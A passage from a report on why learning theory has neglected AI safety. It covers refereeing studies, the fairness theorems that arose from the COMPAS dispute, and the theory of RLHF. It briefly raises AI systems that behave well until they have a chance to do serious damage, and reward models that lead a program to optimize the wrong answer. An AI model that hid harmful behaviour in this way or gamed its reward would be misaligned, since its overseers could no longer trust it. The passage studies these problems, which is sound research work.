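Two people annotated 40 percent of the papers independently. They agreed on 87 percent of their decisions about values, but that figure flatters them, because there were 75 possible values and any one sentence expresses few of them. Kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.45 for the values in each paper. It was 0.60 for societal needs and 0.79 for negative impacts. The exact percentages at the top of the table are therefore soft, while the 2 percent at the bottom is fairly solid. (It describes papers written before NeurIPS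 began, in 2020, to require a statement of broader impact.)

Birhane and colleagues' more useful finding for learning theory is that papers consistently measured "performance" as correctness averaged over individual predictions, all weighted equally, and never discussed the choice. The lethal triage rule would score almost perfectly by this measure. The focus on averages therefore isn't limited to people who prove theorems, and a taste for theorems can't fully explain it.

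The sample mixes applied and theoretical papers, and its categories don't separate safety questions from others. For example, the annotators filed under performance a sentence announcing a proof that unlabeled data can close the gap between robust and ordinary accuracy, although this theorem is about altered inputs, which are a safety question. The sample also contains only papers that became influential, and it records what their authors chose to advertise rather than what motivated them. Academic taste was not the only influence on these authors, since the share of papers with ties to companies nearly doubled between the two pairs of years, to 79 percent.

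In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. They labeled 1,032 sentences by hand for ten values, then used lists of characteristic words to classify the rest. In tests, the classifiers scored between 0.71 and 0.88 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The 32 subfields differed widely. Computer vision abstracts stressed performance, generalizability and novelty, while abstracts in fields such as human-computer interaction were more likely to mention openness.

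In computer science theory, mentions of simplicity declined over the decade, which may mean that the theories became more complex. Of the findings from the two counts, this is the most closely related to learning theory, though the connection isn't very close. The ten values include one for fairness, privacy and ethics and another for societal implications, but none for safety.

### Safety's share of research

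*How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that the large conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR accepted from 2019 to 2026. Based on titles and abstracts, it counted 2,328 of them, or 4.2 percent, as AI safety papers. The share rose from 0.3 percent (nine papers) in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, not including that year's NeurIPS.

The largest topics were interpretability, with 657 papers, and alignment training, with 457. Adversarial robustness had 298. Agent foundations, the most abstract of the 17 categories, had 27. Papers on truthfulness were in a separate class outside safety, so the total may not include the theorems about hallucination.

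*Still a drop in the bucket*, an earlier estimate from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, used a much broader definition of safety, meant to include anything commonly linked to safety or security. It put safety at about 2 percent of all AI research between 2018 and 2023, or some 45,000 articles. The average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. If researchers avoided safety because it damaged their careers, one would not expect safety articles to be cited more, although a few famous papers can raise an average considerably.

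The conference count favours the explanation that attention follows capability, because the share of safety papers rose especially fast between 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT was released. Most of the new authors were not specialists from safety organizations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organization or funder on the project's list of safety groups, but in 2026 only 150 of 954 did. Referees at general conferences evidently accept such work. The count leaves out rejected papers, so it is unknown whether referees accept safety work as readily as other work, and the rising share could reflect more submissions.

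The count did not include COLT, and nobody appears to have published a similar one for it. The claim that safety questions are rare in learning theory therefore rests on impressions and incomplete reading of the literature, including the reading done for earlier sections of this report. Someone with access to the proceedings could count the papers on safety with fairly little effort.

### Experiments on equations and referees

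In 2012 Kimmo Eriksson tested whether mathematics impresses people who can't evaluate it. In *The Nonsense Math Effect*, 200 people with postgraduate degrees each judged the quality of two real abstracts, one from anthropology and one from sociology. To one of the two, chosen at random, Eriksson added a sentence containing an equation that made no sense in context. Of the readers trained in the humanities or social sciences, 62 percent rated the abstract with the equation higher. Among those trained in mathematics, science or technology, 46 percent did, about what chance would produce. COLT's referees are much more like the second group, so the experiment gives little reason to think that empty formulas would fool them. It is more relevant to a hiring committee or funder outside the field.

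Another 2012 study, Tim Fawcett and Andrew Higginson's *Heavy Use of Equations Impedes Communication Among Biologists*, points the other way. It examined 649 papers on ecology and evolution and found that each additional equation per page in the main text was associated with 28 percent fewer citations. The drop was in citations from non-theoretical papers, and equations in an appendix made no difference. This is a correlation, and densely mathematical papers may differ from others in many ways. But it suggests that mathematics hurts an author who wants a broad audience and does little harm to one who writes for other theorists, who are the audience at a specialist conference.

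How reliably do referees judge anything? In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS, then called NIPS, arranged for two separate committees to review the same papers. They chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions, as *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* describes. Four of these dropped out without review, and *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2024) gives the decisions on the rest:

| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
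|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26 percent. If they had accepted the same numbers of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 39 percent. The second committee rejected 21 of the 43 papers that the first accepted, or about half. A repeat of the experiment in 2021, when the conference was five times as large, gave broadly the same results.

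The review form covered quality, clarity, originality and significance. Its lowest score was for a paper that was "trivial or wrong or known". An easy but correct result could get the same score as a false one, which gave authors some reason to keep their results from looking easy.

Noise of this kind could push authors toward theorems if referees agree more about proofs than about other contributions. Neither run of the experiment is known to have tested this. The 2014 papers could be sorted into theoretical and applied ones, but the comparison would be imprecise because neither committee accepted more than 44 papers. Referees also react to facts unrelated to a paper's content. In *Experiments with the ICML 2020 Peer-Review Process*, they scored a paper almost one point lower on a ten-point scale when told that another conference had rejected it. Researchers with unusual questions are more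 likely to need a second attempt, so this bias would affect them more than others if later referees learned of the first rejection.

### What COLT asks for

COLT's own calls for papers are better evidence about learning theory, since COLT is the field's main specialist conference. Long (1998), in *COLT'99 Call for Papers*, invited papers "about the theory of machine learning" and began the list of topics with algorithms for specific classes of hypotheses. By 2005 the first topic in COLT's *Call for Papers* was the analysis of learning algorithms and their ability to generalize. In its 2010 call, COLT mentioned privacy and security among related fields, and welcomed papers with new viewpoints as well as experimental papers that helped explain theoretical results.

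COLT's *Call for Papers* for 2027 lists 23 topics, including domain adaptation, which concerns one form of distribution shift. Privacy and fairness appear as examples of "system constraints", next to memory and communication. The list does not mention safety, alignment, robustness or abstention, though theorists have worked on the last two for years. The call also welcomes other topics. Its page limit now exempts special sections such as an ethics statement, for which COLT's *Call for Papers* for 2026 made no provision.

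COLT has accepted such work despite its omission from the list. It published Cohen and Hutter's paper on pessimistic learners, and in 2019 it gave its best student paper award to Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro's theorem on robust learning. The list also seems to follow researchers' interests rather than direct them. It now includes deep learning and the explanation of empirical phenomena because researchers turned to those topics.

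The instructions for judging papers have been more stable. In its call for the 2018 conference, COLT (2017) told authors that referees would judge contribution, novelty and significance mainly from the main text, so it had to contain enough detail, including parts of proofs, to convince them. The 2027 call repeats this almost word for word. A related conference, Algorithmic Learning Theory (ALT), judges papers on "clarity, significance, and originality", according to its *Submission instructions*. Neither conference defines significance, so the referees, who are mostly people who have published there before, have to decide what it means.

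COLT's *Call for Open Problems* (2026) is more explicit about taste, asking for "beautiful, important, and well-formulated" problems and telling authors not to submit unless a solution would clearly earn a place at the conference. Warmuth's problem about the best possible PAC learner easily meets this standard because everyone would recognize a solution. A problem like "Find a good definition of catastrophe for a learning system" would fail because nobody could say when it was solved. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's question about avoiding irreversible mistakes has a much better chance because they already expressed it in terms of regret and the number of requests for help.

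This is a sensible way to run a session on open problems, but it means that researchers choose the next questions to advertise from those already in a form they recognize.

### Complaints from insiders

The best-known version of the complaint is older than learning theory. In *The Future of Data Analysis* (1962), the statistician John Tukey wrote that a rough answer to the right question, which is often vague, is far better than an exact answer to the wrong one, which can always be stated precisely.

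In *Reflections After Refereeing Papers for NIPS* (1995), Leo Breiman criticized the growing emphasis on theory in the machine learning papers he refereed. He was a former probability theorist who had spent forty years in statistics, which he called "a field plagued with theory". He thought everyone in statistics wanted to be a theorist, partly out of envy of the sciences that rest on mathematics. *To theory or not to theory* (2008), a blog post about the essay, quotes his conclusion that both fields would benefit from "far fewer theorems" and more scientific inquiry and engineering. The blogger admired the essay but still preferred to read papers with theoretical insight.

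Breiman wanted explanations too, and one of the questions he wanted answered in 1995 was why neural networks with very many weights don't overfit. The theorems proved over the next 21 years didn't settle that question, and the random-label experiments then made it famous.

In an attack on his own discipline, Breiman (2001) argued that statisticians' habit of assuming a particular random process behind the data had "led to irrelevant theory". He estimated that only 2 percent of statisticians instead treated the process as unknown and judged a method by how accurately it predicts. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, recalls how much this division bothered him. The eminent statisticians David Cox and Bradley Efron published replies alongside Breiman's paper. Efron thought Breiman exaggerated both the importance of prediction and statisticians' lack of interest in it.

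Cox's reply matters more for safety. He pointed out that people often want predictions for conditions quite unlike those that produced the data, such as the future course of a new epidemic. Accuracy on the existing data is then a poor guide, and some understanding of the underlying process is needed. This objection concerns distribution shift, and it applies to Breiman's remedy as much as to the theory Breiman disliked. A field that dropped its theorems and ranked methods by accuracy on fresh data from the same source would still be measuring average error. Much of machine learning did roughly that, and Birhane and colleagues counted the results.

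John Langford, a learning theorist, blamed referees more specifically. In his blog post *Precision is not accuracy*, he imagines firing a "math gun" at a machine learning problem. The gun is accurate if it points at the target, and precise if it always hits the same spot, even one nowhere near the target. Researchers often don't know how to think about the real problem, so they think very carefully about a neighbouring one. Langford believed referees almost always preferred the resulting paper because precision was easier to check. He also described how authors spoil simple results by generalizing until nobody can follow the theorem or by adding assumptions until the proof goes through, and he saw no easy cure for these problems.

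One reader replied that COLT had rejected a paper of theirs even though the referees called it beautiful and its results interesting. The referees rejected it partly because they suspected that someone might have done it before and partly because the results did not seem difficult enough to prove. ALT then narrowly accepted the paper after similar comments. The reader suspected that COLT would have accepted the same results with a harder proof. This is a single account from a disappointed author, and the suspicion of prior work may have mattered more than the lack of difficulty. Langford, who knew the community well, did not find the account surprising.

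Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt described a wider version of the problem in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). They used "mathiness" for mathematics that impresses or confuses readers instead of clarifying anything, such as a theorem that has little to do with the method a paper proposes. One of their examples came from Steinhardt's own earlier work. They were writing about machine learning as a whole, where an experimental paper may include a theorem it doesn't need. At COLT the theorem is the contribution, so an irrelevant one is harder to hide, though it may still address an unimportant question.

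### Refereeing without agreement

These complaints suggest a mechanism. Suppose a referee receives two papers about triage programs. The first removes a logarithmic factor from a known bound. The referee can look up the definitions and the previous best bound, check the proof, and be sure that the paper makes progress without deciding whether the bound matters to any hospital.

The second paper proposes a new definition of a catastrophic misdiagnosis and proves a modest theorem about it. The proof is as easy to check as the first paper's. But the second paper is valuable only if its definition captures what doctors and patients should worry about, and two competent referees may disagree about that, so an author who needs a publication this year would be wise to write the first paper.

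Hiring can reinforce the preference for theorems. Birhane and colleagues describe acceptance at leading conferences as a valuable commodity for evaluating researchers. A department with one learning theorist may be unable to judge whether a candidate's questions are important, but it can count papers and ask outside experts whether the theorems were hard. Students then learn which problems lead to jobs, and over a few academic generations this could produce a field whose members value rates highly even if none of them meant to neglect other questions.

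In three cases, theorists worked on a question with a precise target. They worked for decades on the logarithmic factor because the target was fixed. They turned malicious noise into a question about sample size. And they made faster progress on learners that ask for help once Plaut, Zhu and Russell had posed the problem in familiar terms.

Publication incentives penalize a paper that introduces a definition, whatever the definition is about, so they don't explain why theorists settled on questions about averages rather than disasters. A theorem about rare disasters is as easy to referee as one about average error once people accept the definitions. The explanation for the original choice must be inheritance, tractability or the weakness of early learning systems. Publication incentives would then have preserved that choice, and perhaps made it harder to change.

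Theorists sometimes reward new definitions generously. Valiant's 1984 paper was mainly a definition with some modest theorems attached, and a field grew from it. Referees may have been right to be unimpressed by many later proposals. The taste for theorems may also have shaped the publication standards, rather than the reverse, if people who enjoy clean proofs chose to work in learning theory and set standards that suited them. In that case, changing the standards would do little unless different people joined the field.

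COLT could gather better evidence by sending some referees a paper with a short proof and others the same result with a needlessly long one. It could also publish the number of papers submitted and accepted on each topic, which would show whether safety papers are often rejected or rarely submitted. Without such data, the record fits biased refereeing and a shortage of good submissions equally well.

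### What the theorems contributed

Theorists have a strong reply to Breiman, because some of their least practical questions led to practical methods. In the late 1980s Kearns and Valiant asked whether a learner that does only slightly better than a coin toss can always be turned into an accurate one. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that it can. His later work with Yoav Freund produced AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm.

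AdaBoost trains a simple rule, gives more weight to the cases that the rule got wrong, trains another rule on the reweighted cases, and so on. The final answer is a weighted vote. If every rule is wrong on at most 40 percent of the weighted cases it was trained on, the error of the vote on the training data after T rounds is at most

e^(−0.02T).

With 1,000 past patients, the bound falls below one in 1,000 after 346 rounds, so the vote makes no mistakes on them. Breiman soon called AdaBoost with decision trees the best off-the-shelf classifier in the world. Probably no one would have asked Kearns and Valiant's question without a formal definition of learning.

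Online learning, the theory of repeated choices, has a similar record. In 2010 John Duchi, Elad Hazan and Yoram Singer derived AdaGrad, a training method that gives each weight in a model its own step size, from a regret bound. Adam, for years one of the most common methods for training neural networks, built on AdaGrad.

Adam is also one of Lipton and Steinhardt's examples of mathiness. The paper that introduced it included a proof that the method converges on convex problems, where the loss is shaped like a single bowl, but Adam was mainly used for neural networks, whose losses are not convex. In 2018 Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar found a mistake that invalidated the proof and constructed a simple convex problem on which Adam never converges to the best solution.

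This story supports both sides. The theorem had added authority without adding much knowledge, and referees had let it through. But because it was a theorem with stated assumptions, other people could show that it was false and identify exactly where the proof failed. A vague claim that a method "works well in practice" is much harder to refute. Proofs keep researchers honest in this way, which would be valuable for claims about safety, where people may have strong commercial reasons to be optimistic.

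Ali Rahimi made the most public defence of rigour in December 2017, when he and Benjamin Recht received an award at NeurIPS for a ten-year-old paper. Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy, which had produced useful techniques based on false theories. He thought this was fine for photo-sharing services but not for systems that affect health care or public debate. He called for simple theorems and simple experiments that explain why methods work. Unlike most earlier critics, he based his argument on what happens when a system fails.

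Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, strongly objected that useful inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He wrote that a similar insistence on theory had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than a decade despite good results. He compared choosing methods because one can prove things about them to looking for lost keys under a street lamp when one dropped them somewhere else.

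LeCun was talking about methods, but the comparison also applies to the choice of questions. A theorist who studies average error because it lends itself to proofs is open to the same criticism. Better taste among theorists and referees would not be enough to answer some safety questions, though, because random samples reveal little about very rare failures.

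## Algorithmic fairness as a precedent

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions treat people and groups justly. What counts as just depends on values, and competent people disagree about it. Learning theorists took up the subject anyway and proved several of its central theorems in 2016 and 2017, soon after a public controversy about a real prediction tool. Anyone could check the data behind the controversy, and the competing definitions of fairness were short enough to prove theorems about. The controversy doesn't fully explain the theorists' interest, though, because the first influential definition came about five years earlier.

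### Similar people, similar treatment

In 2010 The Wall Street Journal described how a credit card company used a tracking network's data about visitors to its website, such as their approximate income, to decide which cards to show them. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) took this as their motivating example in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They proposed that a classifier is fair if it treats similar people similarly. Let M(x) be the probabilities of the possible decisions about person x, and let d(x, y) be a number between 0 and 1 for how much two people differ in ways that matter for the task. The rule is that for every pair of people,

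D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D is the largest difference between the two people's chances of any outcome. If two patients are at distance 0.1 and a triage program sends one to a doctor with probability 70 percent, it must send the other with probability between 60 and 80 percent. Giving everybody the same chances always satisfies the rule, so Dwork and colleagues look for the classifier with the lowest average loss among those that satisfy it. A standard optimization method, linear programming, can find it.

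"Fairness Through Awareness" proposes treating similar individuals similarly, in preference to statistical parity, which requires each group to receive favourable decisions at the same rate. A lender could achieve parity by accepting reliable borrowers from one group and unreliable ones from another. The paper's rule protects every individual, which a requirement on group averages cannot do.

Dwork and colleagues imagined that a regulator or a civil rights organization would supply the distance measure d, but admitted that justifying access to such a measure was one of the most challenging parts of their framework. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) still lists this as a difficulty. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) weakened the rule so that it compares groups of people and needs only a small random sample of distances. It also showed that stronger rules need larger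 samples. The theorists had turned part of a dispute about who resembles whom into a question about sample size, much as others had done with malicious noise.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica argued in *Machine Bias* that it was biased against black defendants. Its reporters had obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request, and matched them with later arrests. The companion article, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, gives counts for 7,214 people with two years of follow-up, from which these rates come:

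| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend (miss rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk (precision) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica objected to the second and third rows. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, pointed to the last row, where a higher-risk rating meant roughly the same thing for both groups. Academics joined the argument, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court cited it in a ruling that upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing (The Washington Post, 2016).

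### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that the two complaints concern quantities tied together by arithmetic. Let p be the base rate, PPV the precision, FNR the miss rate and FPR the false positive rate. Then

FPR = (p/(1 − p)) · ((1 − PPV)/PPV) · (1 − FNR).

To see why, count people. In a group of N, the tool correctly flags pN(1 − FNR). For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, and dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who won't reoffend gives the formula. Now take two groups of 3,000 people, with a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.3 in both:

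| | Group A, base rate 50% | Group B, base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 1,500 | 600 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,050 | 420 |
| All flagged | 1,750 | 700 |
| Wrongly flagged | 700 | 280 |
| Will not reoffend | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 12% |

Among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely as those in the other group to get a high-risk label, although the label is equally reliable in both groups. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 12 percent without missing more reoffenders would require a precision of 86 percent in that group. A judge would then have reason to interpret the same label differently depending on the defendant's group.

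By the same formula, if COMPAS had had its overall precision of 61 percent and its overall miss rate of 37 percent in both groups, its false positive rates would still have been about 42 and 26 percent. Three-quarters of the gap that ProPublica found was therefore unavoidable, unless the tool equalized the false positive rates and let the miss rates differ. The base rates are also somewhat suspect, because they record arrests, which depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes.

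Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related theorem in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, for scores that are probabilities rather than labels. They considered three conditions:

1. Calibration within groups: of the people in either group who receive a score of 0.3, 30 percent reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
2. Balance for the negative class: people who won't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
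3. Balance for the positive class: people who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of those who won't reoffend and y the average of those who will. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to

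x = (p/(1 − p))(1 − y).

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs, the equation can hold for both groups only when y = 1 and x = 0, which means perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that nearly satisfying all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

The theorem applies to human judges as much as to software. It showed that better engineering alone could not have satisfied both ProPublica and Northpointe. It doesn't identify the fairest condition, and Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend one.

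### Equalized odds and its cost

A month after Kleinberg's paper, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) favoured one of the competing fairness criteria, at least for some uses, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Their criterion, equalized odds, requires the same false positive rate and the same miss rate in every group. A weaker version, equal opportunity, applies only to people who deserve the favourable outcome, such as borrowers who would repay. The paper cited two White House reports, from 2014 and 2016, as evidence of demand for such a method.

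Hardt and colleagues showed how to adjust any finished predictor to meet the criterion by changing some of its decisions at random, and how to choose the adjustment with the lowest loss. In the example above, suppose the court insists on a miss rate of 30 percent. The adjustment cannot improve the yes-or-no tool for group A, so it must make it worse for group B. The number of people wrongly flagged in B would rise from 280 to 1,120, and precision there would fall to 27 percent. A more detailed score would leave more options. They saw an advantage in the drop in accuracy because it hurts the decision-maker, who then has an incentive to collect better information about group A.

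They also set sample size aside. With two groups and yes-or-no decisions, the criterion depends on only eight numbers, which anybody with enough records can estimate accurately. They knew the usual theorem well and deliberately departed from it. Moritz Hardt had worked on the 2011 paper, and Nathan Srebro later co-wrote the result on robust learning with Montasser and Hanneke.

### Multicalibration

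A predictor can be calibrated for a whole group and still discriminate against people within it. Suppose 20 percent of a disadvantaged community are certain to repay a loan and the rest are certain to default. A lender who gives everyone there a score of 0.2 is perfectly calibrated, but the reliable borrowers never get a loan. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) addressed this in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* with multicalibration, which requires a predictor to be approximately calibrated on every set in a large collection. The collection can include all groups that a simple rule picks out from the data. If "steady job and no debts" identifies the reliable borrowers, a multicalibrated lender must score them accurately.

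The algorithm repeatedly searches for a set in C and a score for which the average outcome clearly differs from the score, then moves those people's scores to match that average. Each correction reduces the overall squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process stops. This kind of fairness therefore need not reduce accuracy. The search is as hard as agnostic learning, a standard problem in learning theory where no hypothesis need be perfect. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues answered the impossibility theorem by strengthening calibration and giving up balance. They argued that unequal error rates can simply reflect outcomes nobody could have predicted.

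Multicalibration comes closer than the other group definitions to addressing a safety question. The lethal triage rule assigns a tiny risk to patients who are all in danger, so it violates multicalibration if their condition defines a set in C. But the guarantee covers only sets that make up at least a share γ of the population. A simple version of the analysis gives a sample size proportional to 1/γ⁶. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues improved this bound, but rare conditions still require very large samples.

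### New venues and old questions

Fairness researchers set up their own venues. A workshop series that began in 2014 grew into a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, first called FAT\* and now FAccT, where lawyers and social scientists publish alongside computer scientists. In 2020 theorists started a smaller meeting, the Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC), for mathematical work on fairness, privacy and similar subjects. A general theory conference, Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science, had already published both the 2011 definition and Kleinberg's theorem. It explicitly favours new concepts, so authors could submit a good definition there even if the proof was very short. This supports the view that publication standards had been keeping such papers out of other venues.

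Once the definitions had settled, the familiar questions returned. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) compares how many examples successive methods need to bring the error down to ε, after converting them to a common measure. The last column leaves out constants and logarithms:

| Result | Examples grow like | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Hébert-Johnson and colleagues | ε⁻⁷ | 100 trillion |
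| Methods of 2022 and 2023 | ε⁻⁴ | 100 million |
| Best method, with a matching lower bound | ε⁻³ | 1 million |
| Ordinary calibration | ε⁻² | 10,000 |

The paper's lower bound uses Fano's inequality and an artificial family of distributions, as did the bounds Stone's successors proved for regression. It holds only if the number of groups grows slowly as ε shrinks. A hospital that checks a short, fixed list of groups needs a number of samples that grows only as ε⁻², though the constant can double with each group added. In August 2026, *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* extended the upper bounds to forecasts of quantities more complicated than an average.

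*Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) did something similar for statistical parity, which Dwork and colleagues had found inadequate as a criterion fourteen years earlier. It derives the minimax error of a regression that must satisfy parity. When the ordinary prediction problem is the harder part, as it often is for images and text, the parity requirement barely affects the rate. This is useful to an employer legally required to meet parity, but both lines of work take a definition of fairness as fixed and refine what follows from it.

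### What the definitions leave out

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) made the best-known criticism of this approach in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, which FAT\* itself published. Computer scientists routinely separate a component from its surroundings to analyze it. Selbst and colleagues argued that this habit makes technical fixes for unfairness ineffective, inaccurate and sometimes dangerously misguided. The five traps they describe include portability, which is moving a tool to a setting it wasn't designed for, and formalism, which is expecting mathematics to capture everything people mean by fairness.

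Tim Brennan, who helped create the COMPAS score, testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. Yet a Wisconsin judge who had seen a defendant's scores threw out a plea deal for a year in county jail and imposed two years in prison. He later reduced the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given that without the score. If the same score had been used to assign drug treatment, its error rates would have been identical, but a false positive would have meant treatment rather than prison.

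In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021), Ben Green argued more broadly that the field needs to reform its method, moving from formal to "substantive" fairness. He accepted that each mathematical definition captures something desirable, but wrote that there is often a large gap between a formal evaluation and an algorithm's effect on people. He regarded the impossibility theorem as a symptom of analyzing the algorithm too narrowly. The theorem takes the base rates and the decision as given, but a government can change both, for example by responding to a high score with help instead of punishment.

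The theorists had already conceded part of this criticism. Chouldechova wrote that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and she analyzed the penalties that follow a high score as well as the score itself. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues said they addressed only bias that arises during learning, not bias in the data. Dwork and colleagues wanted the measure of similarity to be public and open to debate. These statements show that the researchers knew the limits of their definitions, but a court that buys software certified as fair may not know them.

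The stronger reply is that abstraction showed that every score in every county faces the same conflict, which no study of Broward County alone, however detailed, could have shown. Selbst and colleagues recommended that the analysis include the people who use a system. That seems compatible with theorems, though it makes them harder to prove.

### Effects on practice

The clearest recent evidence of practical use comes from Meta. In *MCGrad* (2025), Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, most of whom work there, describe a multicalibration method that runs in hundreds of the company's models and makes over a million predictions a second. In live tests on 27 models, it significantly outperformed an older calibration method on 24. On another platform, it improved log loss, a standard measure of predictive accuracy, for 89 percent of 120 models. These are the company's own figures, and the method made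 some models slightly less accurate.

Meta's engineers adopted multicalibration, a definition from fairness theory, largely because it improved predictions. Tax and colleagues report that many of the engineers struggled to say which groups needed protection, so MCGrad automatically finds badly calibrated regions from a list of features. The engineers also refused to accept any loss of accuracy. The production results cover accuracy and overall calibration, but don't show whether any disadvantaged group fared better. According to the paper, multicalibration has had little or no uptake elsewhere in industry.

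### Differential privacy

Privacy offers a cleaner success. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed a definition now called differential privacy. A randomized procedure M satisfies it if, for any two databases x and x′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of outputs S,

P(M(x) in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) in S).

Here ε limits how much anyone can learn about one person from the output. Suppose a hospital asks patients whether they use illegal drugs. Each patient secretly tosses a coin, answers truthfully on heads, and on tails tosses again, saying "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A drug user says "yes" with probability 3/4 and anyone else with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. No single answer proves that a patient uses drugs, but if 40 percent of patients say "yes", the hospital can estimate that 30 percent use them.

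Google and Apple have used versions of differential privacy to collect data from users, and the U.S. Census Bureau used it to protect the results of the 2020 census. No fairness definition has comparable standing. Dwork and colleagues showed in 2011 that differential privacy is a special case of their fairness rule, with databases in place of people, and the comparison suggests why it won. The distance between two databases is the number of records in which they differ, and nobody needs to consult a philosopher or a regulator to count them. (Choosing ε is still a value judgment, and users of census data have complained about the noise.)

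The guarantee also holds for every person in every possible database. Theorists could prove a worst-case guarantee this strong because the randomness comes from the procedure itself, which the designer controls, whereas an error rate depends on the world. Safety guarantees may likewise be easier to obtain when they limit what a system can do or reveal and don't require predicting what it will encounter.

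### From fairness to AI safety

The lack of an agreed definition of catastrophe is a weaker excuse for neglecting safety once fairness is considered, because theorists studied fairness without an agreed definition of it. Several precise candidate definitions were enough for them to start, and the most famous theorem in the subject is about the conflict between definitions. It is harder to say whether alignment has candidate definitions that are equally short.

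Other conditions are harder to reproduce. Most of the fairness definitions replace one average with several, one for each group, so theorists could keep nearly all of their tools. ProPublica's data include 1,488 white defendants who didn't reoffend, enough to estimate their false positive rate to within about two percentage points. That many cases would reveal almost nothing about a failure that happens once in a million uses. The 2011 rule, which protects each individual instead of constraining averages, had much more trouble finding users.

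The harm in Broward County had also already happened, and public records documented it. Researchers can similarly count some failures of AI systems, such as false statements by language models or dangerous answers that a safety judge missed, and publishing these counts might attract theorists as the COMPAS data did. But there are no records of a disaster that has not yet occurred, or of thousands of systems that behaved well until they had an opportunity to do serious damage. Unlike ProPublica, which had records of real use, researchers studying these failures would have to provoke the behaviour in tests and then argue that the tests resemble real use.

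## What theorists proved about learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output instead of a hand-written reward. It is one of the main tools for alignment and was used to train ChatGPT, so theorists who studied it were working on an alignment problem from the start. Their early results mostly concerned how many judgments a learner needs to recover a goal that the judges are assumed to have. Other researchers asked what happens when a system optimizes the wrong goal, and recent work on over-optimization has begun to connect the two questions.

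### The method and its preference model

Suppose the hospital wants a program that answers patients' written questions. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but staff can look at two answers and choose the better one. RLHF then has three steps:

1. Train a language model on text. This is the base model.
2. Collect the staff's choices and fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score.
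3. Adjust the base model so that its answers get higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

The second step needs an assumption about how choices relate to rewards. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answer a has reward r(a) and answer b has reward r(b), then

P(staff prefer a to b) = e^(r(a)) / (e^(r(a)) + e^(r(b))).

When two answers have equal rewards, staff choose each with a probability of 50 percent. They choose the better answer with a probability of 73 percent when the rewards differ by 1, and 95 percent when they differ by 3. Staff can therefore make mistakes, but the mistakes are random, and staff are always more likely to choose the better answer than the worse one. The same r describes both what staff choose and what the program ought to maximize.

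### Rates for the true reward

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, described each answer by d numerical features and assumed that its true reward is a weighted sum of those features. With n comparisons, the error in the estimated weights shrinks like √(d/n).

This measure of error gives little weight to answers that staff rarely compared. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four possible answers in which the estimate converges. A program that always gives the top-scoring answer still falls short of the best reward by at least 0.1 on average, for every n above 1.

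In a simplified version, staff compare answers A and B 999 times, and answers A and C once. A is the best answer, and C is worse by 1. Staff have a 27 percent chance of preferring C in that single comparison. If they do, the fitted model scores C highest, and the program gives C to everybody. The average loss is 0.27, and a million more comparisons of A with B would not reduce it.

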